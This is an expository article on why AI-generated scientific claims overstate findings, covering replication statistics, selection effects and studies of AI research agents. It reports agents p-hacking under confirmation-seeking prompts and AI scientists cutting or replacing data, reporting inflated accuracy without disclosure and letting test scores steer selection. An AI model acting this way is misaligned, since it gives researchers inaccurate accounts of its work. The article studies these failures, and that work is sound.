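# Reliability of AI-Generated Scientific Claims: Overstatement, Narrowing Under Testing, and Falsification-Driven Workflows

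## What a scientific claim covers and how testing narrows it

An AI-generated scientific claim is a statement about the world for which an AI system did most of the analysis or reasoning. A claim is AI-assisted if a person directed the work and used AI for parts of it. AI scientists are systems of language-model agents that carry out several research steps in a row, from forming a hypothesis to writing the paper. One of them, The AI Scientist from the company Sakana AI, does machine-learning research. Announcements of AI findings often claim more than later tests support. The finding may be false, or it may be true but apply to fewer cases, have a smaller effect, or be less new than announced.

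### The parts of a claim

In an invented example, an AI system analyses a laboratory screen of 2,000 compounds on one line of colon-cancer cells, grown in dishes from a single patient's tumour. The report states that compound K, which nobody had linked to cancer before, kills 60% of cancer cells by blocking enzyme E, and that the system discovered this autonomously.

That sentence contains six claims. Four are about the cells: a relation (K kills cells), a scope (the cases to which the relation applies, here "cancer cells"), a size and a mechanism. The other two, that the finding is new and that the AI did the work, are about the research. Researchers can test each claim separately.

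| Part | As announced | A possible test | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | K kills the cells | Give some dishes only the solvent that carries K | Nothing, if the solvent kills just as many |
| Scope | Cancer cells | Try thirty other tumour lines, and healthy cells | Colon-cancer lines with one particular mutation |
| Size | 60% of cells die | Repeat with many more dishes | 25% die |
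| Mechanism | K blocks enzyme E | Delete the gene for E, then add K | The cells still die, by an unknown route |
| Novelty | Nobody had linked K to cancer | Search older papers and patents | A 1998 paper reported the effect in a related line |
| AI's share | The system worked autonomously | Read the log of the project | A chemist chose K from the system's list: AI-assisted |

Narrowing means replacing a claim with a weaker one after a test. In the last five rows, something worth reporting remains, and a setback in one row need not affect the others. For example, K can kill a quarter of the cells whether or not enzyme E is involved. The solvent result in the first row, however, removes the relation itself, leaving no claim to narrow.

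Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, divides claims along similar lines, into a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary and a "modal status", meaning whether the author calls something possible, supported, demonstrated or discovered. Modal status matters because an author can overstate a finding without changing any numbers, by writing "demonstrates" where the data are only consistent with the idea.

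Human science offers clear cases of both outcomes. *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) cites a large-sample review of 18 hypotheses that tied particular genes to depression. More than 1,000 articles had investigated those genes, but the review found support for none of the hypotheses. The paper also describes Otto Loewi's experiments on frogs, which suggested that nerves signal by releasing a chemical. Loewi and others later failed to repeat the result, but the claim survived with a narrower scope. The original experiments had used winter frogs, and in summer the frog heart responds to the chemical so differently that the effect is far harder to show.

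A single failed repeat therefore leaves three possibilities: the first result was a false positive, the repeat missed a real effect, or the two studies differed in some condition that matters. Defenders of a false claim can exploit this ambiguity by answering every failure with one more excluded condition. Nosek and Errington describe theories that are narrowed in this way until no prediction follows from them. Loewi's claim avoided this because its narrower version passed new tests.

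### The statistical terms

Cells in a dish die at varying rates, so treated and untreated dishes will differ a little even if K does nothing. The null hypothesis is that K does nothing. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation hold. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress those other assumptions, one of which is that nobody picked the analysis for presentation because of its result.

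A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that K has a 1% chance of being inert. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people with scientific training interpret such figures. The more than 15,000 participants ranged from students to statisticians and teachers of research methods. Some participants in every group misread the figures, and a common mistake was to treat the p-value as the probability of a hypothesis.

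Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or lower. Choosing that cut-off in advance sets the Type I error rate, which is how often a test indicates an effect when there is none. If researchers test many inert compounds, about 5 in 100 will give a significant result. Power is how often a test detects an effect that exists, so a test with 80% power detects a real effect of the expected size in about 8 of 10 attempts.

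The false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false, can't be calculated from these two figures alone, because it also depends on how many real effects there were to find. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 compounds truly kill the cells and the test has 80% power. It will pick out about 80 of them, but it will also pass about 95 (5%) of the 1,900 inert compounds. More than half of the 175 hits are then false, although the Type-I error rate is still 5%.

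Held-out data offer one protection. The laboratory sets some dishes aside, the system searches the rest for promising compounds, and researchers look at K's effect in the reserved dishes only afterwards. Because those dishes played no part in choosing K, they give a fair test of the relation and its size. But they come from the same cell line and laboratory, so they cannot support a claim about "cancer cells" in general.

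### Same data, new data, new conditions

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes three kinds of check. A result is reproducible if the same data, code and methods yield it again. It is replicable if a study that collects its own data on the same question reaches a consistent result. It is generalizable if consistent results appear in other contexts or populations. Some fields swap the first two terms, so it helps to check which test a "reproduced" finding passed. Nosek and Errington add robustness, which is tested by analyzing the same data in a different way.

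For compound K, rerunning the code could expose a mislabelled column. Such errors are not rare. SCORE, a DARPA-funded programme on the credibility of social science, included a rerun of the original code for 143 papers. According to The New York Times (2026), about 9% of the results came out completely different and another 14% were only roughly the same. But even a perfect rerun would not show whether K would kill the next batch of cells. That requires repeating the experiment on fresh cells, and finding out how widely the result holds requires testing other tumour lines. An AI agent with access to the files can rerun the code and reanalyse the data by itself, but experiments on fresh cells need a laboratory.

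The line between new data and new conditions is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because no repeat is exact and every replication also tests slightly different conditions. Nosek and Errington propose counting a study as a replication only if every possible outcome would change confidence in the original claim. A failure in breast-cancer cells counts against K if the claim was about "cancer cells", but it would be little evidence against a claim about colon-cancer lines with one mutation.

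### How much human findings shrink

Overstatement is much older than AI science. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. The replication teams used original materials when available, asked the original authors to review their plans and registered their protocols publicly. They compared results by converting effects to correlation coefficients, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The average effect was 0.403 in the original studies and 0.197, about half as large, in the replications. The original effect was stronger in 82 of the 99 pairs that could be compared.

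Low power does not explain the gap. If the 97 original positive findings had all been true and accurately measured, the replications should have produced about 89 significant results, but they produced 35.

The number of findings that "failed" depends on the measure used. Only 36% of the replications were significant, but when the Collaboration pooled original and replication data, 68% of the effects it could combine remained significant. Pooling is the more lenient measure because it carries over any inflation in the original results. The cause of the decline is less certain than its size. Selective publication and reporting would produce it, but the Collaboration could not rule out that differences in samples, settings or the quality of the replications also contributed.

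*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a much larger study from the SCORE programme, has since found the same pattern in 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, and about half of the papers replicated by the usual test of significance. Some decline was to be expected because the team had selected only positive results, and a study that overestimates its effect is more likely to reach significance. Laboratory biology has a similar record. According to The New York Times, fewer than half of the results held up when researchers repeated 50 cancer-biology experiments on animals and human cells.

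Testing can narrow the scope of a claim as well as reduce the effect size. *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* reports that follow-up studies of complex topics commonly identify conditions that severely limit where a finding applies.

If the effect reported in an AI-generated claim halves when the study is repeated, the claim has held up no worse than the average psychology finding in the 2015 project. A list of AI claims that shrank under testing cannot show that AI makes overstatement more common unless they are compared with human work of the same kind that was tested just as strictly.

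### Where a claim can grow inside an AI scientist

An AI scientist typically starts from a question, searches the literature, forms a hypothesis, runs an analysis, interprets the output and writes a report. Each step can expand a different part of the claim.

The question can make a claim too broad before any data are collected. If a user asks which compounds kill cancer cells, the title may repeat that phrase even though the screen covered only one cell line. A literature search that misses the 1998 paper leads the system to report a known effect as new. When forming a hypothesis, a language model may suggest enzyme E because published papers connect it with similar compounds. This suggestion is reasonable and becomes an overstatement only if the report presents it as a result. During analysis, the system may process the data in several ways and keep the version with the largest effect,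 which inflates the reported effect size and makes the p-value meaningless.

Describing numerical results in words can greatly broaden a claim. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) discusses an error called "inference by false ascent", in which someone redescribes a specific measure in more abstract terms and then applies it to everything the abstract term covers. For example, the journal impact factor began as an aid for librarians choosing which journals to buy. People came to treat it as a measure of "scientific impact", and then used it to judge single articles and their authors. Lee's subject is software that scores research, but findings can be overextended in the same way, as when a researcher describes cell death in a dish as "anticancer activity", which sounds like a treatment.

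A claim can also grow when the work is reported. Li distinguishes the literal claim, the exact sentence on the page, from the claim that a title, figure or press release implies. Every sentence about K might be accurate while the headline still leads readers to expect a drug. The AI system need not be the source of this growth, since the people who announce the work may be the ones who choose the word "autonomously".

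### Fitting the claim to the evidence

As a remedy, Li proposes a separate step after testing, called claim calibration. Evidence E licenses a claim C when the support it provides, Sup(E, C), covers the support the claim requires by the standards of its field, Req(C). The calibrated claim is the strongest statement that the evidence licenses and that goes no further than the original. Blanket hedging is therefore also a calibration error, since it can make a claim weaker than the evidence allows. If the evidence falls short, researchers can gather more or weaken the claim.

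Li offers a seven-level ladder for ranking claims. The levels are a bare proposal (L0), support from a model or simulation (L1), a controlled experiment (L2), independent confirmation (L3), evidence of a causal mechanism (L4), general knowledge within stated limits (L5) and practical application (L6). Li places much of the evidence from AI science around L1 to L3 and warns that public language can drift towards L4 to L6. He gives no count to support this estimate. A single ladder also fits the claim about compound K imperfectly, because deleting the gene for E could refute the proposed mechanism while tests on other cell lines confirmed the claim's scope.

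One of Li's worked examples starts from the sentence "The AI Scientist autonomously performs scientific discovery." Li contrasts this claim with evidence that such systems can generate machine-learning ideas, write code, run experiments, produce figures and draft manuscripts. They have also obtained workshop-level review results, though acceptance standards are usually lower at workshops than at main conferences. Li's calibrated version says that The AI Scientist automates "substantial portions" of the production of machine-learning research outputs and can produce workshop-level manuscripts under constrained benchmark and review settings.

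Almost every part of the claim has changed. "Scientific discovery" has become the production of code, figures and papers, the scope has narrowed from science to machine learning under set conditions, and "autonomously" has become a share of the work. Li also states that the evidence does not support a claim of general autonomous discovery across fields. The remaining achievement is considerable. But the new wording rests on one author's judgement, and "substantial portions" is not a specific share of the work, so it would be hard to say what result could show that it is an overstatement.

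## Why selected first results are too strong

A claim can be too strong even when its wording matches the data exactly, because of how someone picked the result. Researchers tend to report the results that look best, and these have usually benefited more from luck than the rest, so repeating the same study tends to give a weaker result. This happens with both human researchers and AI systems, but AI agents can search through far more results before anyone picks one.

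### The share of positive findings that are true

In the invented screen of 2,000 compounds, only 80 of the 175 hits were real. The same count works for any set of tested hypotheses. Let π be the share of the hypotheses that are true, P the power of the test and α its Type I error rate. True hypotheses that test positive make up a share πP of the total, and false hypotheses that test positive make up (1 − π)α. The share of positive findings that are true is then

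πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

which is 1 minus the false discovery rate. Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is true, power is 80% and the error rate is 5%. True positives come to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and false positives to 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the share is 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64. More than a third of the positive findings are false, although nobody has done anything wrong.

The result depends heavily on π. If half of the hypotheses are true, 94% of the positive findings are true, but if one in a hundred is true, only 14% are. A system that proposes many unlikely hypotheses will therefore produce positive findings that are mostly false, even with sound statistics. Nobody knows π for a real field, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

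### Ten tries instead of one

Now suppose that an analyst tries ten analyses of each hypothesis and reports any positive result. If there is no effect and the analyses are independent, the chance that all ten are negative is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the false positive rate rises from 0.05 to 0.40. Power also rises, to almost 1, because a real effect also has ten chances to be detected. The share of positive findings that are true falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.40), or about 0.22. If power had stayed at 0.8, the share would be 0.18.

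| Independent analyses tried | Chance of a positive if there is no effect | Chance of a positive if the effect is real | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.40 | nearly 1 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.64 | nearly 1 | 0.15 |

In practice, analyses of one dataset are not independent. They use the same people and measurements, so a second analysis often agrees with the first. The figures for ten and twenty tries therefore illustrate the upper end of the damage. If ten correlated analyses are equivalent to only three independent ones, the share is 0.44. Extra tries still add false positives faster than true ones, although one test on fresh data would remove most of the false ones.

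An analyst can select results without intending to mislead. Most datasets allow many defensible choices about which cases to exclude, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. This freedom is called analytic flexibility. Using it to push a p-value below the threshold is called p-hacking, and stopping the analysis once the result "looks right" has the same effect on the error rate.

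### The winner's curse

Selection also inflates findings that are true. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and a study measures it with a standard error of 0.2, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. To be significant at the usual level, an estimate in the right direction must exceed 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.392, nearly double the true effect.

About 17% of such studies will clear the threshold. If estimates follow a normal distribution, the mean of those that do is

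0.2 + 0.2 × φ(0.96) / (1 − Φ(0.96)) ≈ 0.50

Here 0.96 is the distance from the truth to the threshold in standard errors, φ is the height of the normal curve at that point, and 1 − Φ is the area beyond it. The average reported effect is 2.5 times the true one, an overestimate known as the winner's curse. An exact repeat would give 0.2 on average, so the effect would seem to shrink by 60% even though the true effect had not changed.

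The overestimate is much smaller when a study is precise relative to the true effect. With the same standard error and a true effect of 0.56, power is 80% and the mean reported estimate is 0.63, about an eighth too high.

The winner's curse occurs even without a significance threshold. An analyst who makes ten independent estimates of the true effect of 0.2 and reports the largest will report 0.51 on average. If the true effect is zero, the largest of the ten will still average 0.31.

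### Cheap agents and the number of tries

The time each analysis took used to limit how many a researcher could try. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own code, can finish analyses in minutes instead of weeks. A researcher can therefore explore many more, but classical statistics assumes that the hypotheses were fixed before anyone looked at the data.

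In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. After a few minutes, the agent reported that it had compared all pairs of variables and that the strongest significant finding linked more education to fewer leisure activities each month, with a correlation of −0.23 and a p-value of 0.019.

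A p-value of 0.019 would be fair evidence if it came from a single planned comparison. But ten variables, for example, make 45 pairs. If those comparisons were independent and the data were pure noise, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.019 or lower would be about 58%. Claude Code disclosed the search, so a reader can discount the result, but anyone who was passed only the correlation wouldn't know to do so.

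### Opposite instructions, same data

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same data and opposite goals. The data came from the 2017–2018 round of NHANES, a US health survey that measures vitamin D in the blood and scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27 with the PHQ-9 questionnaire. They asked Agent A for an analysis consistent with the hypothesis that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms, and Agent B for one consistent with no association.

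Agent A found that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% CI 0.023 to 0.068 points lower, p = 0.0006). Agent B found that scores were 0.0005 points higher for every additional 1 nmol/L (95% CI −0.0050 to +0.0060, p = 0.855).

The estimates conflict less than they appear to because their units differ, although Fa and Culjak present the conclusions as conflicting. Per 10 nmol/L, Agent B's estimate is +0.005, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060, which is wide enough to include Agent A's estimate of −0.045. Agent A's effect is also tiny. A person with 50 nmol/L more vitamin D would score about 0.2 points lower on the 27-point scale.

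The instructions also determined much of each analysis. Agent A had to use the survey's weights and adjust for income, education, body mass index and smoking, among other things. Agent B had to leave the survey design out of its main model, adjust for little more than age and sex, and restrict the sample. Each agent could try one more specification if the first result was unwelcome, but had to report both. The experiment therefore shows how easily someone who knows which choices help can get an agent to reach the conclusion they want. With one run per agent and such detailed prompts, it provides little evidence about whether agents would find those choices by themselves.

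Fa and Culjak use the example to explain why agents' success in programming may not carry over to science. A programming agent can run each version of its software against a specification and tests. Wrong programs fail, so every round leaves fewer candidates. A data-analysis agent has no such check, because changing the exclusions or the model leaves the data the same, and each round can add another plausible account of them. Only new measurements can show which account is wrong. Fa and Culjak conclude that agents' results in empirical science should count as hypotheses until experiments confirm them, and they propose a publishing standard built on attempts at refutation.

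The contrast is a matter of degree. Software tests catch only the errors that somebody thought to test for, and held-out data can expose many chance findings without a new experiment. But if, for example, depressed people have less vitamin D because they spend less time in the sun, held-out data from the same survey would show the same association, and the causal claim would still be wrong.

### Thousands of AI analysts

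Human analysts also disagree about the same data. In one project, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents on those data, on data from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and on US election surveys that relate television news to political views.

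The agents ran on four language models. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose its own exclusions, variables and statistical model. The prompts came in five versions: neutral, sceptical of the hypothesis, favourable to it, and two that asked for confirmation. A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and rejected those with invented results or serious methodological errors. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

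Even among the runs that passed, estimates in the election data ranged from negative to positive. Changing the prompt from the sceptical version to the strongest request for confirmation also raised the share of runs that reported the hypothesis as supported, by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 in the programming trial.

The experiment provides fairly direct evidence that agents will p-hack when asked. The first confirmation-seeking prompt told the agent to search exhaustively for the strongest evidence, use no held-out data and present the most favourable defensible analysis as the main one. It also described the task as a stress test, which may have made the request look legitimate. The stronger version added that the agent must reach the goal by whatever means and keep the purpose of the exercise out of its report. The auditor rejected 53% and 57% of the runs under these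 two prompts, compared with 21% to 23% under the other prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rejection rate rose from 5% under the neutral prompt to 48% under the strongest one. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in conclusions but did not close it, so some slanted analyses passed the audit.

*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* is a Stanford University technical report by Asher and colleagues (February 2026). Bertran and colleagues cite it as showing that language models can fit their conclusions to a researcher's apparent preferences.

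Milder prompts had less influence in Bertran and colleagues' study, where describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a stronger effect from prompts that assigned agents opposing prior beliefs. Those agents often reached opposing conclusions from the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The two studies used different prompts and datasets, so it is unclear how strong a prompt must be to sway an agent's conclusions.

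Results can vary even when nobody pushes the model toward a particular answer. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), repeated runs with identical settings gave different results, although the study covered only one task and did not let the models revise their code. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) is more reassuring about numerical results. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each tested twenty times, from the same prompt, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The paper's subtitle describes the agents as diverse in method and consistent in their empirical results, but vulnerable in interpretation.

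A fixed plan leaves less room for choice. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents one human team's written specification from the red-card project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure. The choices the team had left undocumented did not change the conclusion, so the finding held up well, at least against reanalysis.

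Users also cannot rely on an agent's restraint alone. According to *Inference after coding agents*, coding agents show some caution about p-hacking, which is useful but gives no statistical guarantee. The paper proposes rerunning the agent on many subsamples of the data to measure how selectively it reports results. Researchers record whether the agent picks an analysis more often when that analysis happens to look favourable, and can then correct the reported result. This would not work with human analysts, because they remember what they saw the first time.

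### When the test data become part of the search

Machine-learning research has a built-in check. Researchers train a model on one set of examples, tune it on a validation set and measure its accuracy on a held-out test set. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined whether two AI scientists, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, follow this procedure. They ran four controlled experiments on a task they had invented so that the systems could not know the answers from their training data. In this task, a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

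The systems had to pick four of twenty benchmark datasets, whose names gave no hint of their difficulty. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist chose roughly evenly across five difficulty levels until the researchers showed it the best previous score on each dataset. The share of its choices in the easiest level then rose from 18% to 47%.

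**Use of test data in training.** Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, which limits accuracy to about 80% or 70% unless a system trains on the test data. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist did so. But Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one of its twenty runs and generated a synthetic dataset in another, and neither paper mentioned it. The AI Scientist cut down or replaced the data in five of its twenty runs and reported 100% accuracy in three of those five. Its papers did not always disclose the change.

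**Choice of metric.** The researchers defined two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors to the test labels to make one look worse. They found no sign that the systems deliberately reported the better-looking measure. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the measures. When one particular measure came first, it reported only that measure in all twenty runs, even when the other looked better. The AI Scientist often reported both, but sometimes replaced them with a measure of its own.

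The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory both generate several candidate projects and score them to decide which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist picked the candidate with the best training and validation results in 82% of 200 trials and the weakest in none. After the reversal, it picked the best in 31.5% and the weakest in 49%. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted less, from 78.5% to 43.5% for the best candidate and from 1% to 10% for the weakest.

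The test scores therefore influenced the selection, although neither system had trained on the test data. Because of the winner's curse, a test set that helps to select a model no longer gives a fair estimate of that model's accuracy. Luo and colleagues did not measure how much this inflates published scores, but the size of the test set allows a rough estimate. For five equally good models with a true accuracy of 80%, reporting the best score would add at most about half a percentage point on average with 10,000 test examples, and about two points with 500, which could be the entire improvement a paper reports.

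These faults are hard to see in a finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether projects contained a given fault, using 200 projects for each of the four kinds, half of them faulty. With the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the code and the trace logs, which record each step of the work, it was right 74% of the time and caught 78% of the faults instead of 47%. It still raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. The researchers had also planted some of the faults themselves, so subtler ones may be harder to find. A reviewer who receives only the paper lacks most of the evidence about how the system selected its results.

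### Ideas that scored lower once people tried them

Selection can happen before any data exist, when someone picks the most promising ideas. In an earlier study, expert reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the model's ideas also led to better research.

The study recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on language-model prompting. Of these ideas, 24 came from an AI system and 19 from human experts, and the researchers did not know which. Each researcher worked on the idea and wrote a short paper, spending 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. A pool of 58 expert reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, then scored the results. The table gives average scores on a scale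 from 1 to 10.

| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four scores. They lost their lead and ended up slightly behind on average, but that final difference is not significant when each idea counts once, so the study does not establish that the AI ideas were worse.

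Si and colleagues found part of the explanation in the reviews. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and they also noticed weak baselines and high computing costs. To save time and money, the researchers had also replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one for six AI ideas, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

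The selection of the AI ideas may also have contributed to the drop. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system in the earlier study generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Such a ranking favours good ideas, but also ideas that merely read well. If human reviewers like the same features, their first scores will be too high for the same reason that the largest of ten estimates is too high. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require executing some of the low-ranked ideas. Their AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and concerned only prompting methods, so the size of the drop may differ for newer systems and other fields.

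## How AI agents overstate findings and hold on to them

An AI system can make two errors even when every number is correct and nobody selected the result because it was large. It can describe a result more broadly than the data support, and it can keep a conclusion after evidence contradicts it. In the hypothetical screen, for example, it might see compound K kill cells that lack the gene for enzyme E and still claim that K kills cells by acting on E. Neither error affects the p-value, because both happen after it is calculated.

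### Where Kosmos reports go wrong

Kosmos is an AI scientist from Edison Scientific. A user gives it a dataset and an open-ended question, and it runs data-analysis and literature agents in parallel for up to 12 hours. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code, reads 1,500 papers and produces three or four reports. Each statement in a report cites either a paper or the notebook that contains the code.

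Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), the developers of Kosmos, took 102 statements from three of its reports and sorted them by whether they came from data analysis, the literature, or a synthesis interpreting both. Expert scientists then ran their own analysis or searched the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited, and marked each statement as supported or refuted.

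| Type of statement | Statements | Supported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

The counts follow from the published percentages, since no other whole numbers both match them and add up to 102.

The gap matters because synthesis turns results into a finding. "These substances increased" is a data statement, while "the cells switched on a repair pathway" is a synthesis, which is more likely to appear in a title or press release. A reader who takes 79.4% as the chance that a report's main message is right will therefore be too optimistic. Citations also help less with syntheses. A reader can check a number by rerunning the notebook, but checking an interpretation also requires judging whether it follows from the notebook and the cited papers.

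One of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present shows how a sound analysis can lead to an overextended interpretation. Kosmos received unpublished measurements from the brains of mice in a cooled, torpor-like state that protects against brain injury. It closely reproduced the human team's analysis, with almost identical estimates for the 15 leading metabolites, and reached the same main conclusion, that the cooled brain recycles the building blocks of DNA and RNA. But Kosmos also ruled out that the brain was making more of those building blocks from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues note that the data could not settle this. The measurements showed how much of each substance was present at one moment, and measuring production requires samples over time.

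Three reports are too few to give a reliable accuracy rate for Kosmos as a whole. With only 19 synthesis statements, the 95% confidence interval around their 57.9% accuracy rate runs from about 36% to 77%. If the statements were independent, chance would produce an accuracy gap at least as wide as the one between synthesis and data analysis about 2 times in 100. But statements from the same report share data and reasoning, so the evidence for a real difference is somewhat weaker than that. The developers also chose the reports, which they described as representative.

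A "refuted" mark does not always mean Kosmos made an error, because two defensible analyses of the same data can disagree. The two-way verdict also groups statements that go slightly too far with statements that are simply wrong. The audit is good evidence that errors concentrate in interpretation, but it does not measure how many of them are overstatements.

### Wider claims in summaries of research

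Measuring overstatement directly requires a fixed text to compare the claim with. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) asked language models to summarise published papers, so each summary could be compared with its source. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

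Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways of broadening a result. A summary can replace a statement about a limited group with a generic, which is a sentence about a whole category with no quantity, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". It can change the past tense ("patients improved") to the present ("patients improve"), which makes the result sound like a standing fact. It can also turn a description into a recommendation. They counted a text's conclusion as generalised if the text contained at least one such claim.

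According to one abstract, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease, and left out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries did under each of three prompts: a plain request, a request to work step by step, and a request not to introduce inaccuracies.

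| Model | Plain request | Step by step | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Most of the errors made the conclusions broader. Under the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 conclusions and narrowed 3. Careless errors would probably be split more evenly, as they were for the older Claude 2, which broadened 10 of 200 conclusions and narrowed 13.

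Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to generalise. Across the whole study, that prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% CI 1.11 to 3.26), although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may bring it about, but they did not test this idea. Another possible explanation is that the prompt produced longer summaries. One broad sentence was enough for a summary to count as generalised, so longer summaries had more chances to include one, and the main analysis did not adjust for length. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the output, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

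The three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend them for this work. That reading is generous for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose count was 40 against 20 in the originals (p = 0.064). This result is compatible with a real but smaller tendency to broaden claims.

Specialists had summarised the same 100 medical articles for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries as in these human ones (odds ratio 4.85, 95% CI 3.06 to 7.70). This comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and *Journal Watch* is a demanding standard. University press officers, for example, might have overgeneralised at a rate closer to that of the models.

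A claim broader than the original text can still be true. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as the standard and did not ask whether the evidence justified the broader claim. That is a fair test of a summary, since the reader wants to know what the paper found.

All ten models are now old. A later study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), tested how the newer ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 interpret research claims, not how they summarise them. The models, 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, rated 18 research conclusions. The scale for how widely a conclusion applied ran from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Laypeople rated generic statements as broader and more credible than most scientists did. The models rated them higher still, although the team had predicted that laypeople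 would give the highest ratings.

The result suggests that a model might write generics so freely because it treats them as wide-ranging and well supported. The ratings don't show whether current models still broaden their summaries. This matters for AI scientists because a system like Kosmos builds hypotheses on many papers that its agents have summarized. If the summaries omit the limits of the original studies, the system may propose a mechanism for compound K based on results that don't apply to the cells in question.

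### Evidence that agents collect and then ignore

An AI scientist that runs its own tests can also ignore the results. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains, then examined the agents' reasoning in a sample of the runs.

In four domains the agent carries out a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. In three others it has to work out something hidden: the ions in a solution, the structure of an unknown molecule or the layout of a resistor network. Planning how to synthesise a molecule falls in between. In the ion task, the agent adds reagents to a simulated sample, heats it, performs flame tests and observes colours and precipitates. The sample is limited, so every test should help distinguish between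 the remaining candidates.

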